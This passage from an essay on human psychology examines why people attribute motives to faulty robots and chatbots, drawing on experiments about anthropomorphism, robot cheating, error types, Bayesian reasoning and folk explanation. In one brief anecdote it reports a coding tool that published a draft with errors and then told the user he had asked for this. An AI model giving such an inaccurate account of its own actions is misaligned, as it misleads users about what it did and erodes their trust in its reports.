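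Time and attention probably matter too. Waytz cites experiments by Deborah Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset in which adults became more willing to accept that natural events happen for a purpose when another demand occupied their minds. Young children and people with Alzheimer's disease show the same tendency. People seem to think of a purpose first and need some effort to replace it with a causal explanation. A startled user in the middle of a task would find that effort difficult.

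### Feeling that one understands

People feel they understand something better once they have attributed a motive to it. In another 2010 experiment, Waytz and his colleagues showed participants short films of moving shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot. They told participants to write about two of these as if they were human and about the other two objectively. Participants then rated how well they understood and could predict each one. They gave higher ratings to the two they had described in human terms, even though the experimenters had chosen which two those would be.

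The participants only rated their confidence, and nobody checked whether their predictions came true. Waytz acknowledges this, and asks whether anthropomorphizing a chess computer helps anyone beat it, or anthropomorphizing cancer helps anyone survive it. Dennett would expect it to help with the chess computer, whose moves do follow from the aim of winning. With the tenant's chatbot, as with Dennett's lectern, the confidence is misleading, though the tenant may stay confident until she asks for soup.

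Seeing a motive behind a single fault can also lead people to expect more faults. Waytz mentions research in which describing the stock market in human terms led people to expect its current trend to continue. He connects this with the common assumption that intentional behaviour takes skill and that skilled behaviour continues. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks the chatbot is plotting should expect it to keep plotting, and she may read an ambiguous reply next week as part of the plot.

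*The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* concludes that uncertainty may lead people to see minds, and that seeing minds may in turn make them feel less uncertain. This would help explain why explanations that appeal to a mind persist. Such an explanation brings immediate relief whether or not it is true, and people who feel they understand an event have less reason to test their explanation.

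### Harm as a second trigger

In October 2003, a tiger bit the entertainer Roy, of the duo Siegfried and Roy, in the neck during their Las Vegas show. Many people said that the tiger had gone crazy, but the comedian Chris Rock objected that it "went tiger". Waytz opens his chapter with this story as an example of how people explain an animal's behavior when something goes wrong. The attack was both unexpected, after almost 30 years of performances, and harmful, and either fact could have led people to explain it by the tiger's state of mind.

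Carey Morewedge tried to isolate the effect of harm in *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009). His first experiments used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts the division or leaves both with nothing. Participants received offers and judged whether a human or a computer had made them. They attributed unusually bad offers to a human more often than unusually good ones.

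The difference remained when Morewedge reran the game with human partners who had no financial stake in it. In the first version, the difference could have been sensible, because a human proposer kept whatever the other player didn't get and so had a reason to be stingy that a computer lacked.

Morewedge then studied gambles, in which participants judged whether an impartial person had influenced the result. They were most likely to think so when they lost. Morewedge had made explicit that wins and losses were equally probable, so by the odds, a loss was no more surprising than a win. He calls the pattern a *negative agency bias*.

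Morewedge's participants judged whether someone else was involved, not whether a computer wanted them to lose. The closest parallel among chatbot users would be the suspicion that a person is typing the replies or that the company has rigged them. To attribute a motive to the chatbot itself, users would also have to assume that the chatbot is the agent behind the bad event. People easily make that assumption about something that talks, but these experiments don't test it.

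### Six-month-olds and a mechanical claw

Babies are unlikely to have learned this bias from years of dealing with people who let them down, or to use it to avoid blaming themselves for a loss, as adults might. Hamlin and Baron (2014), in *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, showed 40 infants aged about six months a puppet show in which a toy horse struggled to open a transparent box with a toy inside. For half of the infants, a mechanical claw helped the horse lift the lid. For the other half, the claw pushed the lid shut, and the horse did not get the toy.

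Infants can't say whether they think a claw has goals, so the researchers measured how long they looked. Each infant watched the claw from the first part reach repeatedly for one of two toys, until the infant's attention had dropped by half. The researchers then swapped the toys' positions. Sometimes the claw took a new path to the same toy, and sometimes it followed the old path and grasped the other toy. An infant who thinks the claw wants the first toy should look longer when it grasps the other one, because its goal seems to have changed. Earlier studies had found that infants react this way to a human hand but not to a claw.

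The infants treated the claw as having a goal if they had seen it shut the box, but not if they had seen it help. In a control experiment, another claw replaced the horse, so the movements were similar but there was no animal whose wishes the first claw could frustrate. Hamlin and Baron conclude that the bad outcome produced the effect, not the claw's movement.

The difference between the two groups was statistically significant and moderate in size, accounting for about 15% of the relevant variation, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the researchers found a borderline result for this comparison with 16 infants in each group, then added four more to each. They disclose this and describe it as common in infant research, but adding participants after looking at the data raises the chance of a false positive. Second, the side the claw had reached towards also affected the infants'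 looking times, slightly more than helping or hindering did, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Bad, or only unexpected

Unpredictability seems to be enough to make people look for an agent, even without harm. An unpredictable dog in a video threatens nobody, and neither does a robot whose movements earn a viewer some money. Harm also seems to have this effect even when it isn't unlikely, if Morewedge's gambles are a fair test. It is unclear whether harm works through a separate mechanism or by strengthening people's wish to explain what happened.

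Waytz favours the second answer. He cites older research showing that bad outcomes call for more explanation than good ones, and he reads Morewedge's results as another case of effectance. The framework for robots mentioned earlier ties effectance both to anxiety about uncertainty and to how important it seems to predict the other agent. A loss could make prediction seem more important, as payment did in the robot experiment. This would also fit studies on religion that Waytz cites, in which people explaining a case of suffering were more likely to bring in a God with plans, and people who had lost control believed more strongly in such a God.

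Hamlin and Baron lean towards the first answer, on which a bad outcome is itself a cue to agency, as eyes or self-propelled movement are. They point out that the two possible mistakes have very different consequences. Mistaking a snake for a garden hose can be fatal, whereas the reverse mistake may only ruin a lawn. A mind shaped by such dangers could well be quick to see agents where there is damage. The infants they tested also had nothing at stake themselves, since the horse lost the toy.

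However, the infants may have begun to treat the claw as an agent because the first event surprised them, rather than because it ended badly. They looked at the stage for 8.1 seconds on average after the claw shut the box, compared with 4.5 seconds after it helped. They may have found the bad ending more important, or they may have expected the horse to succeed and been surprised when it didn't. They did not look significantly longer at the hindering claw's later movements in general, which counts against the idea that they merely found it more interesting but doesn't rule out surprise at the first event.

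Hamlin and Baron note that adults also infer agents behind particularly good events, though less strongly than behind particularly bad ones. They add that people scold a computer that fails them, but it is hard to imagine anyone praising one for working well. This contrast may be weaker with chatbots, since many users thank them.

Chatbot faults usually combine unpredictability and harm in different amounts. The tenant's extra message was bizarre but did her no harm. Dwyer's coding tool published a draft with its errors still in it and then told him that he had asked for this, and he described its reply in the language of psychological abuse. Two anecdotes can't separate the effects of surprise and harm, but an experiment with four versions of a chatbot could. Two versions would spoil the user's letter and two would improve it, and in each pair one would act the same way every time and the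 other unpredictably. If surprise is the stronger trigger, users should talk about what the two unpredictable versions want, including the one that helps them. If harm is stronger, they should talk that way about both versions that spoil the letter, even after the fault has become routine.

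## Which failures look deliberate and which look like breakdowns

A robot might fail to put a toy in a box because it drops the toy on the way or because it throws the toy aside. Both failures can be surprising and both leave the toy out of the box, so surprise and harm may not be enough to predict which robot people will credit with a motive. Several research teams have studied this by giving a robot a task and varying the kind of error it makes.

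### Robots that cheat at games

Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, describe a 2010 experiment in which Short and colleagues had a robot play rock-paper-scissors fairly, announce that it had won when it had lost, or change its losing gesture to a winning one. People talked more to the robots that cheated, which the researchers counted as a sign that they saw an agent. They also attributed more agency to the robot that changed its gesture than to the one that made false announcements. This makes sense if people were considering a fault as the alternative, because a robot that misreads the hands will announce the wrong winner, but few faults would change a losing gesture to the winning one.

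Litoiu and colleagues went further in 2015 with a robot that changed its hand to win, to lose, to turn a loss into a tie or to turn a win into a tie. All four changes break the rules, but participants were more likely to see the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than when it made any of the other changes, so strange behaviour alone can't explain the effect. The effect could come from the robot's apparent goal or from the participant's loss, which are hard to separate because a robot that cheats to win also makes the other player lose.

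Litoiu and colleagues took their result as evidence that people have a "cheating detector", which evolved to protect them from exploitation. Yasuda and colleagues list two rival explanations. One is the bias towards seeing an agent behind bad outcomes. The other is that cheating breaks a social norm, and breaking any norm suggests a mind. For example, the norm is enough to explain why a man puts an empty container in a bin, but if he drops it in the street, people explain it by something about him, such as laziness.

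To test the norms explanation, Yasuda and colleagues had 80 people each play 30 rounds against a NAO, a small humanoid robot that an experimenter operated from outside the room. The first two times the robot lost after round ten, it changed its hand and declared victory, swore, or told the winner "you still suck at this game", depending on the group. In the control group, it said that it needed to stretch its hand. Cheating, swearing and insults all drew strong reactions at the time, but swearing and insults more often amused people, while cheating more often provoked anger, confusion or surprise.

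After the game, participants described the robot in writing. Two coders, who did not know which version each person had played, looked for signs that the writer saw the robot as an agent or thought it had beliefs, intentions or desires. Only the cheating robot scored significantly higher than the control on these measures. One participant complained that the robot had "rigged the game in his own favor".

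This is weaker evidence than it may seem that cheating has a special effect. The groups that heard swearing or insults also described the robot as an agent more often than the control group did, and the cheating group did not differ significantly from them. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The robot also repeated the same curse or insult word for word, which Yasuda and colleagues think may have made it seem more robotic.

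On average, 35% of the words that cheated participants spoke during the game came in the rounds when the robot cheated. In the control group, 7% came in the rounds when the robot stretched its hand. But a false result gives people something to dispute, and many would also protest at a vending machine that kept their money, so the written descriptions are better evidence that participants saw the robot as an agent.

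People who only watch the cheating also seem to respond to it. In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014), 179 people watched videos of the board game Battleship in which a human or a NAO robot sometimes cheated by moving a ship out of the line of fire and calling the shot a miss. On a seven-point scale of intentionality, the human was rated 5.02 when playing honestly and 5.81 when cheating, while the robot's rating rose only from 4.91 to 5.29. The difference between the two increases fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers suspect that the single question about intentionality confused people. Viewers found even the honest robot fairly intentional simply because it was playing a game, so cheating had less room to raise its rating than one might expect.

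### Dropping a toy and throwing it

Cheating has an obvious purpose, but a robot's error can look deliberate even without one. Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019), in *When robots appear to have a mind*, borrowed the psychologist Bernard Weiner's theory of how people judge one another's failures. If a student fails a test after working hard, others blame a lack of ability, which she can't control, and tend to feel sorry for her. If she fails because she went out partying, they blame a lack of effort, which she could have controlled.

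In one study, 63 people watched videos of a NAO robot failing at seven tasks. In one task, the robot had to put a toy giraffe in a box. One group of 31 participants saw the toy slip from its hands on the way, while the other 32 saw the robot grasp the toy properly and then throw it away. The other six tasks also had one version that suggested a lack of ability and another that suggested a lack of effort. Participants rated the robot's agency, meaning its control over the situation and its ability to make its own decisions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.12 for failures of ability and 2.80 for failures of effort.

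This difference is large for such studies, but even the second score is below the middle of the scale. Participants rejected human descriptions of the robot altogether, usually by choosing "not at all", in 44% of their answers about failures of ability and 26% of their answers about failures of effort. The throw made people less likely to deny that the robot had anything like a mind, but it didn't convince most of them that the robot was making its own decisions.

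Unpredictability may explain part of the result. Participants also found the robots in the second group less predictable, and when the researchers adjusted for this statistically, the difference in agency became much smaller, though it remained significant. The difference in how far participants credited the robots with beliefs, goals and feelings disappeared. However, participants rated everything at about the same time, so the adjustment can't show what caused what. People may find a robot harder to predict because they think it is wilful. Van der Woerdt and Haselager add that the robots may have seemed playful or stubborn, which would make them seem more humanlike regardless of what people thought about their effort.

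"Lack of effort" is an odd description of a throw, which takes more effort than letting go. The form of the movement may matter more than the effort. When the toy slips, the robot has begun the right action and failed to finish it, so the viewer can still see what it was supposed to do. A throw is a different, complete action, which is hard to see as a clumsy attempt to put something in a box. The robot that changes its hand to win also completes a different action from the one the rules require, and in that case its purpose is obvious too.

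### The InStance Test

Another team compared the effects of a wrong note and an endless loop using the InStance Test, a questionnaire of robot photographs that Marchesi and colleagues developed. Its 34 scenes show iCub, a humanoid robot, doing ordinary things such as grasping an object or looking at a person. For each scene, participants move a slider between a mechanical description and a mental one. The slider starts at 50 and runs from 0 (entirely mechanical) to 100 (entirely mental). A person's result is their average over all the scenes.

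The first 106 people to take the test averaged 40.7, slightly on the mechanical side. Averages for individual scenes ranged from 10 to 78, and participants tended to move the slider well to one side or the other. So a score near 41 usually means that someone explained some scenes mechanically and others mentally, rather than being unsure about all of them. People switch between the two kinds of explanation for the same robot within minutes, much as Dennett thought a chess player could with a computer.

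Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, gave the test to 353 French speakers and reduced it to the 12 scenes that measured the tendency most consistently. Scenes where iCub interacts with a person averaged 50.8, and scenes where it is alone averaged 30.6. People who disliked ambiguity and unpredictability scored slightly higher, as effectance motivation theory would suggest, but the correlations were weak, at about 0.2.

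An experimenter can give the test before and after people meet the robot to see whether the meeting changed their scores. *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* (Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people watched films with iCub. Their scores rose if the robot greeted them and reacted to the films as a person might, such as by laughing at a funny scene, but did not change if it only beeped.

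The test asks people to judge photographs of the robot in other situations, not to explain an error they have just seen. A change in score therefore shows how the error affected their view of the robot in general. Someone could decide that a wrong note was an accident and still score higher afterwards.

### Wrong notes and endless loops

In *Effects of erring behavior in a human-robot joint musical task*, Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2021) had people play a melody with the robot iCub and programmed it to err in 60% of the repetitions. For half of the participants, iCub made a humanlike error by pressing a wrong key. For the rest, it stopped playing the melody and moved back and forth between two keys in an "endless" loop. Participants took the InStance Test before and after playing, and those who saw the loop became less inclined to explain iCub's behaviour by mental states.

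*Exploring the Influence of Human‑Likeness on Attributing Intentionality to Robot Errors* (Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, 2025) reports that a robot's pressing the wrong key sustained the mental explanations people were already giving. Cheating had a different effect. A pianist has no motive for hitting the wrong key, but her mistake makes sense only if she was trying to play something. People can likewise see a robot's wrong note as a slip and continue to talk about what it is trying to do, without supposing that it wanted to spoil the tune.

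People explain errors by intention in at least two ways. They may say that the robot changed its hand because it wanted to win, which gives a motive for the error itself. Or they may say that it thought the next note was a G, which attributes a belief and an aim to the robot but treats the error as an accident. People seem to give the first kind of explanation for errors that serve a goal, and can give the second for errors that resemble human slips. Getting stuck in a loop between two keys serves no goal in the game and resembles few mistakes that pianists make.

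Repetitive behaviour may seem more mechanical the longer it goes on, even when the robot is working properly. In *Repetitive Robot Behavior Impacts Perception of Intentionality and Gaze-Related Attentional Orienting* (Abubshait and Wykowska, 2020), people identified letters on two screens while the robot iCub looked towards one screen or the other. They also took the InStance Test, scored here from 0 to 10, on which higher scores mean explaining the robot's behaviour more by intentions than by mechanics. Scores had risen by an average of 0.57 after 96 rounds and 0.58 after 176, but by only 0.08 after 256. This is only a hint, because the COVID-19 lockdown limited the study to 27 of the planned 63 people and scores varied a good deal from person to person.

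### When malfunction raises mind attribution and when it lowers it

These results need not contradict the survey by Waytz and his colleagues, in which people who had more frequent computer malfunctions attributed more mind to their computers. "Malfunction" in that survey covers anything from a file lost just before a deadline to the same error message every morning, and the robot studies suggest that people would explain these differently.

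People also began with different views of the machines. Most owners presumably treat an ordinary computer as a device and attribute little mind to it, so a strange failure can only increase that attribution. iCub has a face, and the participants in the musical experiment had just been playing a melody with it. If they had already begun to treat it as a partner, a mechanical loop could have reminded them that it was a machine.

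Predictability accounts for more of the difference, since Waytz's later experiments linked mind attribution to unpredictable behaviour. A robot moving back and forth between two keys is very predictable once it has started, even if the start is a surprise. People can therefore wonder why a failure happened and see the answer in the failure itself, if it obviously looks like a stuck machine. Surprise and harm prompt people to look for a cause, and the form of the error helps determine whether they attribute the failure to an agent.

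### Weighing an agent against chance

Bayes' rule shows how someone could weigh these explanations. In its odds form, it reads

odds of a motive after the error = odds of a motive before the error × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing an error if there is a motive behind it, divided by the probability of seeing it if something has merely broken. Even a very improbable error leaves the odds of a motive unchanged if it is equally improbable under both explanations.

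In *Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes* (2019), Hayley Dorfman and colleagues tested whether people reason in roughly this way about hidden agents. They ran two experiments, with 80 and 255 people, in which hidden agents could cause some of the good or bad outcomes. Participants learned less from bad outcomes when a hidden agent tended to cause them, and likewise for good outcomes. They seem to have discounted results that someone else might have caused.

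*Causal Inference Gates Corticostriatal Learning* (Dorfman, Tomov and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the task set in the Wild West. A player repeatedly chooses one of two mines and finds either gold or rocks. In some territories a bandit secretly replaces the gold with rocks on 30% of turns, and in others a tycoon leaves extra gold equally often. When nobody interferes, the better mine gives gold 70% of the time and the worse one 30%.

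Suppose a player in the bandit's territory has worked out which mine is better, chooses it and finds rocks. Before she looked, the odds that the bandit had interfered were 3 to 7. She was certain to find rocks if he interfered and had a 0.3 probability of finding them if he didn't, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The odds become 10 to 7, a probability of 59%. If she had found rocks in the worse mine, where she would expect them 70% of the time without interference, the probability that the bandit was responsible would be only 38%. A loss is therefore more suspicious in the better mine. Similarly, a user may find a strange reply more suspicious from a chatbot that has worked well for months than from one that often fails.

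Cohen, Nussenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning*, gave a similar game to 90 people aged 7 to 25. Players blamed rocks most often on a robber who only took gold, less often on a sheriff who interfered at random, and rarely on a millionaire who only gave gold away. Adolescents' and adults' choices also fitted models based on Bayes' rule. Children under 13 usually blamed the right character, but when choosing a mine they seemed to treat every result as if it came from the mine itself.

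People can judge sensibly whether an agent or chance caused an outcome when they know how the game works. The experimenters told these players that an agent existed and what it did, and players in the 2021 version also knew how often it interfered. A chatbot user has to guess all of this. They must also judge how likely a breakdown is to produce the text they see, and most users have little idea what a language model's breakdowns look like.

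### A worked example with a chatbot

Suppose a user initially thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a strange output from her chatbot comes from something it wants or feels, and a 90% chance that it comes from a breakdown. The probabilities in the table are invented to show how the rule works, and nobody has measured them.

| What the chatbot does | Probability if it has a motive or feeling | Probability if it has broken down | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a motive or feeling afterwards |
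|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscounts the score in a quiz so that it beats the user | 50% | 2% | 25 | 74% |
| Fills the screen with one line about sorted pairs | 0.1% | 3% | 1/30 | 0.4% |
| Fills the screen with one anguished sentence | 20% | 0.1% | 200 | 96% |
| Fills the screen with one anguished sentence, and the user knows that loops can seize on any sentence | 20% | 5% | 4 | 31% |

The quiz resembles the robot that changes its hand. A scoring error could favour either player, but this one gives the chatbot what a cheat would want, so the user's suspicion rises from 10% to 74% (odds of 1 to 9 become 25 to 9). The line about sorted pairs resembles the loop between two keys, and the user's suspicion drops from 10% to almost nothing.

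The anguished loop combines a mechanical form with humanlike content, which the robot at the keyboard could not do. Google's Gemini has produced such loops. The last two rows of the table describe the same text and use the same estimate of how likely a distressed chatbot is to write it. The user changes only her estimate for a broken one. At first she thinks a breakdown would almost never produce a fluent sentence about suffering, perhaps because the breakdowns she knows are frozen screens and error codes. Once she learns that a loop can repeat any sentence, her probability that there is a feeling behind the text falls from 96% to 31%.

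This is still three times her starting estimate, because she thinks distress would produce such sentences more often than a breakdown would. If she decided the two were equally likely to produce them, the ratio would be 1, the loop would not be evidence about the chatbot's feelings, and her estimate would return to 10%.

A user can therefore reason correctly and still reach a bad conclusion because she misjudges how often a fault produces meaningful text. The tenant whose chatbot wrote her next message may make this mistake. If she assumes that a broken program produces gibberish, a polite question about rent looks like strong evidence of a plan. But a model that runs past the end of its reply will often write a plausible next message, so she should expect something like that question from this fault.

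She can also get the starting odds wrong. The theory that the chatbot wants to turn her against her landlord predicts the question about rent very well, but she came up with the theory only after reading the question. Before that, it was one of a great many things a chatbot might want, and it deserved only a tiny share of the 10%. She has fitted the motive to the fault, just as one can fit desires to Dennett's lectern. If she then gives that motive the whole 10%, she counts the same evidence twice.

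### From robots to chatbots

None of these robot experiments examined how people explain a chatbot writing the user's lines, repeating itself or drifting out of character, so applying the results to chatbots involves some guesswork.

When a robot drops a toy, viewers can see it slip from the hand, and seeing where the action failed may be much of why the drop looks accidental. Readers of a text can't see the process that produced it. A message written in the tenant's name looks equally finished whether the software missed a stopping point or someone arranged for it to appear. If complete actions look more deliberate than interrupted ones, role bleed should look more like throwing the toy than dropping it, even though its cause is more like that of a drop.

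The errors in the experiments were deliberate in one sense, because the researchers planned them. A participant who thought that someone meant the robot to cheat would have been right about the experimenter. In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, a person was controlling the robot. When a system fails because it lacks a stop rule, nobody intended the failure unless someone left the rule out on purpose.

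The robots also said very little, mostly from a script, and people judged them mainly by what they did. A chatbot's faults are in its language, and the user can ask about them and get another fluent answer. The experiments don't show how people weigh a mechanical pattern against words that express a motive, as they would have to when a chatbot keeps repeating anguished statements.

Persona drift is even harder to compare with the robots' errors, because it can develop over many turns, while those errors were sudden. Esposito and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Imamura, Terada and Takahashi as evidence that when a robot's complex behaviour settles into a pattern and then departs from it, people interpret the departure as deliberate opposition. Users might interpret a chatbot the same way if it turns cold after being polite for an hour. But if its manner changes slowly enough, they may never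 notice a break in the pattern.

### The effect of appearance

Most of these experiments used one of two humanoid robots, NAO or iCub. Esposito and colleagues reported in 2025 that no study had compared a humanlike robot with a mechanical-looking one making the same error. They expect people to see a humanlike robot's errors as more purposeful, and to tend to explain a mechanical-looking robot's errors as accidents or design faults. They cite brain scans in which regions associated with thinking about other minds became steadily more active the more humanlike a robot was, but those scans did not concern errors.

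Bayes' rule can make their question more exact. Appearance might change only the odds that people start with. Suppose a humanlike appearance raises the starting odds of a motive from 1:9 to 1:3. With the same invented ratios as before, the probability of a motive would rise from 74% to 89% for an error that serves a goal, but would still be only about 1% for a meaningless loop. If so, looking human would make an AI's cheating seem more deliberate but would barely change how people explain a loop.

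Appearance could also change what people expect from a breakdown. Someone who sees bare metal and cables may easily imagine a loose connection, and so may think that a broken machine could produce almost any movement. The likelihood ratio would then depend on the body. Chatbots have no body, but companies give them names, voices and manners of speaking, which might affect either users' starting odds or the likelihood ratio. An experiment could separate these effects by giving a plain chatbot and one with a name and a personality the same set of faults. If the personality changes only the starting odds, it should multiply the odds users assign to a motive by the same amount for every fault.

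## How people settle on a particular motive

A user who decides that an agent caused a fault still has to work out what the agent wanted. The tenant could suppose that the chatbot wanted to turn her against her landlord or that it wanted to save her money, and the message about rent fits either motive. Psychologists have studied how people infer one another's motives, mostly using short written stories, and some have used similar stories that include robots.

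### Malle's account of explanation

The psychologist Bertram Malle argues in *Folk Theory of Mind* (2005) that when people explain behaviour, they first decide whether it was intentional, and that this decision determines what kind of explanation they look for. "Intentional" here has its everyday meaning, "on purpose", which is narrower than Dennett's.

In 1997 Malle and Joshua Knobe asked people what it means to do something intentionally. Respondents consistently mentioned a desire for some outcome, a belief that the action would cause it, an intention to perform the action, and awareness of performing it. When people judged particular acts, they also required skill. For example, most people would call it luck if a beginner hit the bullseye with her first dart, even though she wanted to hit it and was trying to.

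Malle acknowledges that people often go by cues instead of checking all five conditions. A chatbot's fault can supply misleading cues that a frozen screen does not. The message in the tenant's name is well written, which looks like skill, and it follows naturally from her complaint, which looks like awareness of what she is doing.

If people think a behaviour was unintentional, they explain it by *causes*, as when they say Anne yawned because she slept badly. If they think it was intentional, they usually give *reasons*, the beliefs and desires that led the agent to decide on it. For example, Anne waters her plants because she wants them to grow. A reason must be something the agent was at least dimly aware of, and it must make the action sensible from the agent's point of view.

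People can also explain an intentional act with background facts about the agent, which Malle calls the *causal history* of the reasons, as in "Anne invited Ben to dinner because she is friendly." Anne's friendliness helps explain why she wanted Ben's company, even though she did not think "I am friendly, so I should invite Ben." Finally, people sometimes mention *enabling factors*, which explain how the agent succeeded. A week of practice explains how a basketball player made her free throws, but not why she wanted to make them.

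How people explain a behaviour seems to depend heavily on how intentional they think it is. In a study of 20 behaviours, the more intentional people rated a behaviour, the more its explanations cited reasons instead of causes, with a correlation of at least 0.9.

### Six comments on the tenant's chatbot

*F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, 2000) gives researchers rules for classifying real explanations. One rule is to check whether the explanation still makes sense when rephrased to end with "and that was her reason for choosing to", followed by the behavior. Eating too many cherries fails this test as an explanation for a stomach ache, because nobody chooses to have one. The table applies the scheme to six invented comments on why the chatbot wrote the tenant's next message.

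| Comment | Class | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Nothing told it to stop after its reply." | Cause | The message was an accident of the software |
| "It lost track of whose turn it was." | Cause | The message was an accident, though a mental one |
| "It wanted me to fall out with my landlord." | Reason | A desire led it to write the message |
| "It thought I was too timid to ask." | Reason | A belief led it to write the message |
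| "It's just pushy." | Causal history | A trait lies behind whatever reason it had |
| "It had my whole chat to copy my style from." | Enabling factor | This explains how it managed to sound like her |

"It lost track of whose turn it was" refers to what the chatbot knew, but Malle would class it as a cause because it treats the message as a mistake. He calls such causes "mechanical" even when they are mental, because they produce behaviour without a decision. A researcher who counted words such as "thought" and "knew" in user complaints would therefore overestimate how many users suspected the chatbot of having a plan.

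"It's just pushy" is a causal history if the user thinks the chatbot chose to write the message, and a cause if the user thinks the chatbot couldn't avoid writing it. The word "lazy" poses a similar difficulty in the coding manual, since it can describe a passing state or a lasting trait. Neither counts as a reason, because people don't act on the thought that they are lazy.

If the tenant asks for a soup recipe and the chatbot adds a message there too, that can count against a grudge. But she still can't tell whether the problem is a trait, such as pushiness, or a software fault, such as a missing stop, because either could produce the extra message.

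*People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (De Graaf and Malle, 2019) compared how people explain what robots and humans do. *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* (Edwards and Edwards, 2022) cites the study for the finding that people use the same "conceptual toolbox" for both. Inferences about mental states can be subtle because people often leave out the mental verb. "It did that to annoy me" contains neither "want" nor "think", but under Malle's rules it still attributes a desire.

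### Choosing among motives

Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni propose that people judge explanations of behaviour by their *simplicity* and their *rational support*, meaning how well the supposed motive would justify the action. In two experiments on what another person liked or disliked, participants' judgements fitted both principles. In a third, on what the person knew or believed, participants seemed to rely on rational support alone.

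If users judge chatbots the same way, they should prefer explanations that cite one strong desire to those that cite a mixture of weaker ones. "It wants to turn me against my landlord" is simpler than "it wants to save me money and also enjoys imitating people". The third experiment suggests that people may have less of a preference for explanations with fewer beliefs. If the tenant added that the chatbot knew the law and knew she was angry and short of money, her theory might seem just as good to her.

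People may also favour bad motives. The philosopher Joel Walmsley and Cathal O'Madagain call this the worst-motive fallacy. In *The ‘Worst Motive’ Fallacy*, they gave each of 323 people one of four stories about a character with a good and a bad motive for the same plan. In one story, a politician wants to hire a computer engineer because he needs work, and because she hopes he will send messages telling her opponent's supporters to vote on the wrong day. He refuses to send them, so she can either hire him for ordinary maintenance or hire a hacker who will mislead the voters.

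Participants predicted what the character in a story would do and rated each of her two motives from −10 (very bad) to +10 (very good). Across the four stories, the worse they rated a motive relative to the other, the more likely they were to predict that the character would act on it. When asked what they would do themselves, participants tended to choose the opposite.

The evidence for a general preference for the worst motive is weak. The main result in the first experiment only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). The published version, *The Worst-Motive Fallacy*, adds an experiment with 967 people and a wider range of stories. The effect appeared again in the original stories but not in the new ones. There is stronger evidence that people expect characters to behave worse than they themselves would, because the added experiment found this again.

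The original participants may not have been mistaken, either. Another character is deciding between buying a friend a present and robbing a pensioner, and seriously considering robbery reveals a good deal about what kind of person he is. Walmsley and O'Madagain foresee this objection and reply that readers also know about the good motive, so they have no grounds to treat the bad one as the main one. That reply seems too quick, because few people who buy presents are also considering robbery.

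Walmsley and O'Madagain say their result supports Hanlon's razor, the advice not to attribute to malice what stupidity can explain. But their characters are never stupid or incompetent. The experiment compares bad motives with good ones, whereas a user with a broken chatbot has to choose between a motive and a malfunction as the explanation. At most, the result suggests that once the tenant assumes some motive, stirring up trouble may come to mind more readily than saving her money.

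Even an apparent kindness can look suspicious if nobody explains it. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch describe studies in which a person or robot made an overly generous offer, such as a cookie plus $2, and people imagined hidden risks or bad intentions. Unrequested advice on how to avoid paying rent might similarly make users wonder what the chatbot stands to gain.

### Harmful side effects

People sometimes call a harmful result intentional even when they know the agent did not want it. *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003) describes a company chairman who approves a new programme purely to make money. He knows that the programme will harm the environment in one version and help it in the other, and in both he says he doesn't care about the environment.

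Of the people who read that the environment suffered, 82% said that the chairman had harmed it intentionally. Of those who read that it benefited, 77% said that he had *not* helped it intentionally. Knobe had only 78 respondents, but Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, repeated the experiment with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found a larger gap. In their study, 90.5% called the harm intentional and 7.5% called the help intentional.

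This result is hard to reconcile with the five conditions, because the chairman has no desire to harm anything. Malle argues that the conditions define the concept and settle disputes about it, but that people take shortcuts in everyday judgements. Others think moral judgement is part of the concept itself. Philosophers still disagree about whether the respondents are making a mistake.

Researchers also disagree about why people call the harm intentional but not the help. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* uses behavioural and neural evidence to argue that emotion explains the judgement about harm, while ideas about what is statistically normal explain the judgement about help. *Cold Side-Effect Effect*, however, reports that emotion does not account for the influence of moral considerations. Uttich and Lombrozo, as summarised in *Explanation in Artificial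 Intelligence* (2017), attribute the pattern to whether a norm is broken, even if the norm is not moral.

If the explanation from norms is right, and breaking a rule is enough to make people see intention, the effect would extend to many more chatbot faults. In role bleed, for example, a chatbot writes another person's side of the conversation. This does little harm but breaks an obvious conversational rule, so users might see intention in it even when they have nothing to be upset about.

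Harm may also affect judgements about what the agent knew. According to the review *Moral judgment as information processing*, people are more likely to say that the chairman knew about the outcome, decided to bring it about and was in favour of it when the outcome is harmful than when it is helpful. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to free up space on her computer, and it deletes her wedding photographs. Unlike Knobe's readers, who knew from the story that the chairman foresaw the harm, she has to guess whether the agent registered what was in the folder, and the loss may push her towards thinking that it did.

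Tests with artificial agents have given mixed results. In *You Did That on Purpose!*, Kegel and Ghanem (2024) compared a human, an android (a robot built to look human) and a less lifelike humanoid robot, and found the side-effect effect for the human and the android but not for the humanoid. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), by contrast, people attributed mental states such as knowledge and desire to robots and humans to similar degrees. A chatbot has no face but writes much as people do, so it is hard to say which of Kegel and Ghanem's robots it resembles more.

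### Inferring an attitude from assigned words

Chatbots often say things because someone told them to. An operator can assign a character in the system prompt, and a user can ask for an argument she disagrees with. Edwards and Edwards tested whether people take such instructions into account when the speaker is a robot.

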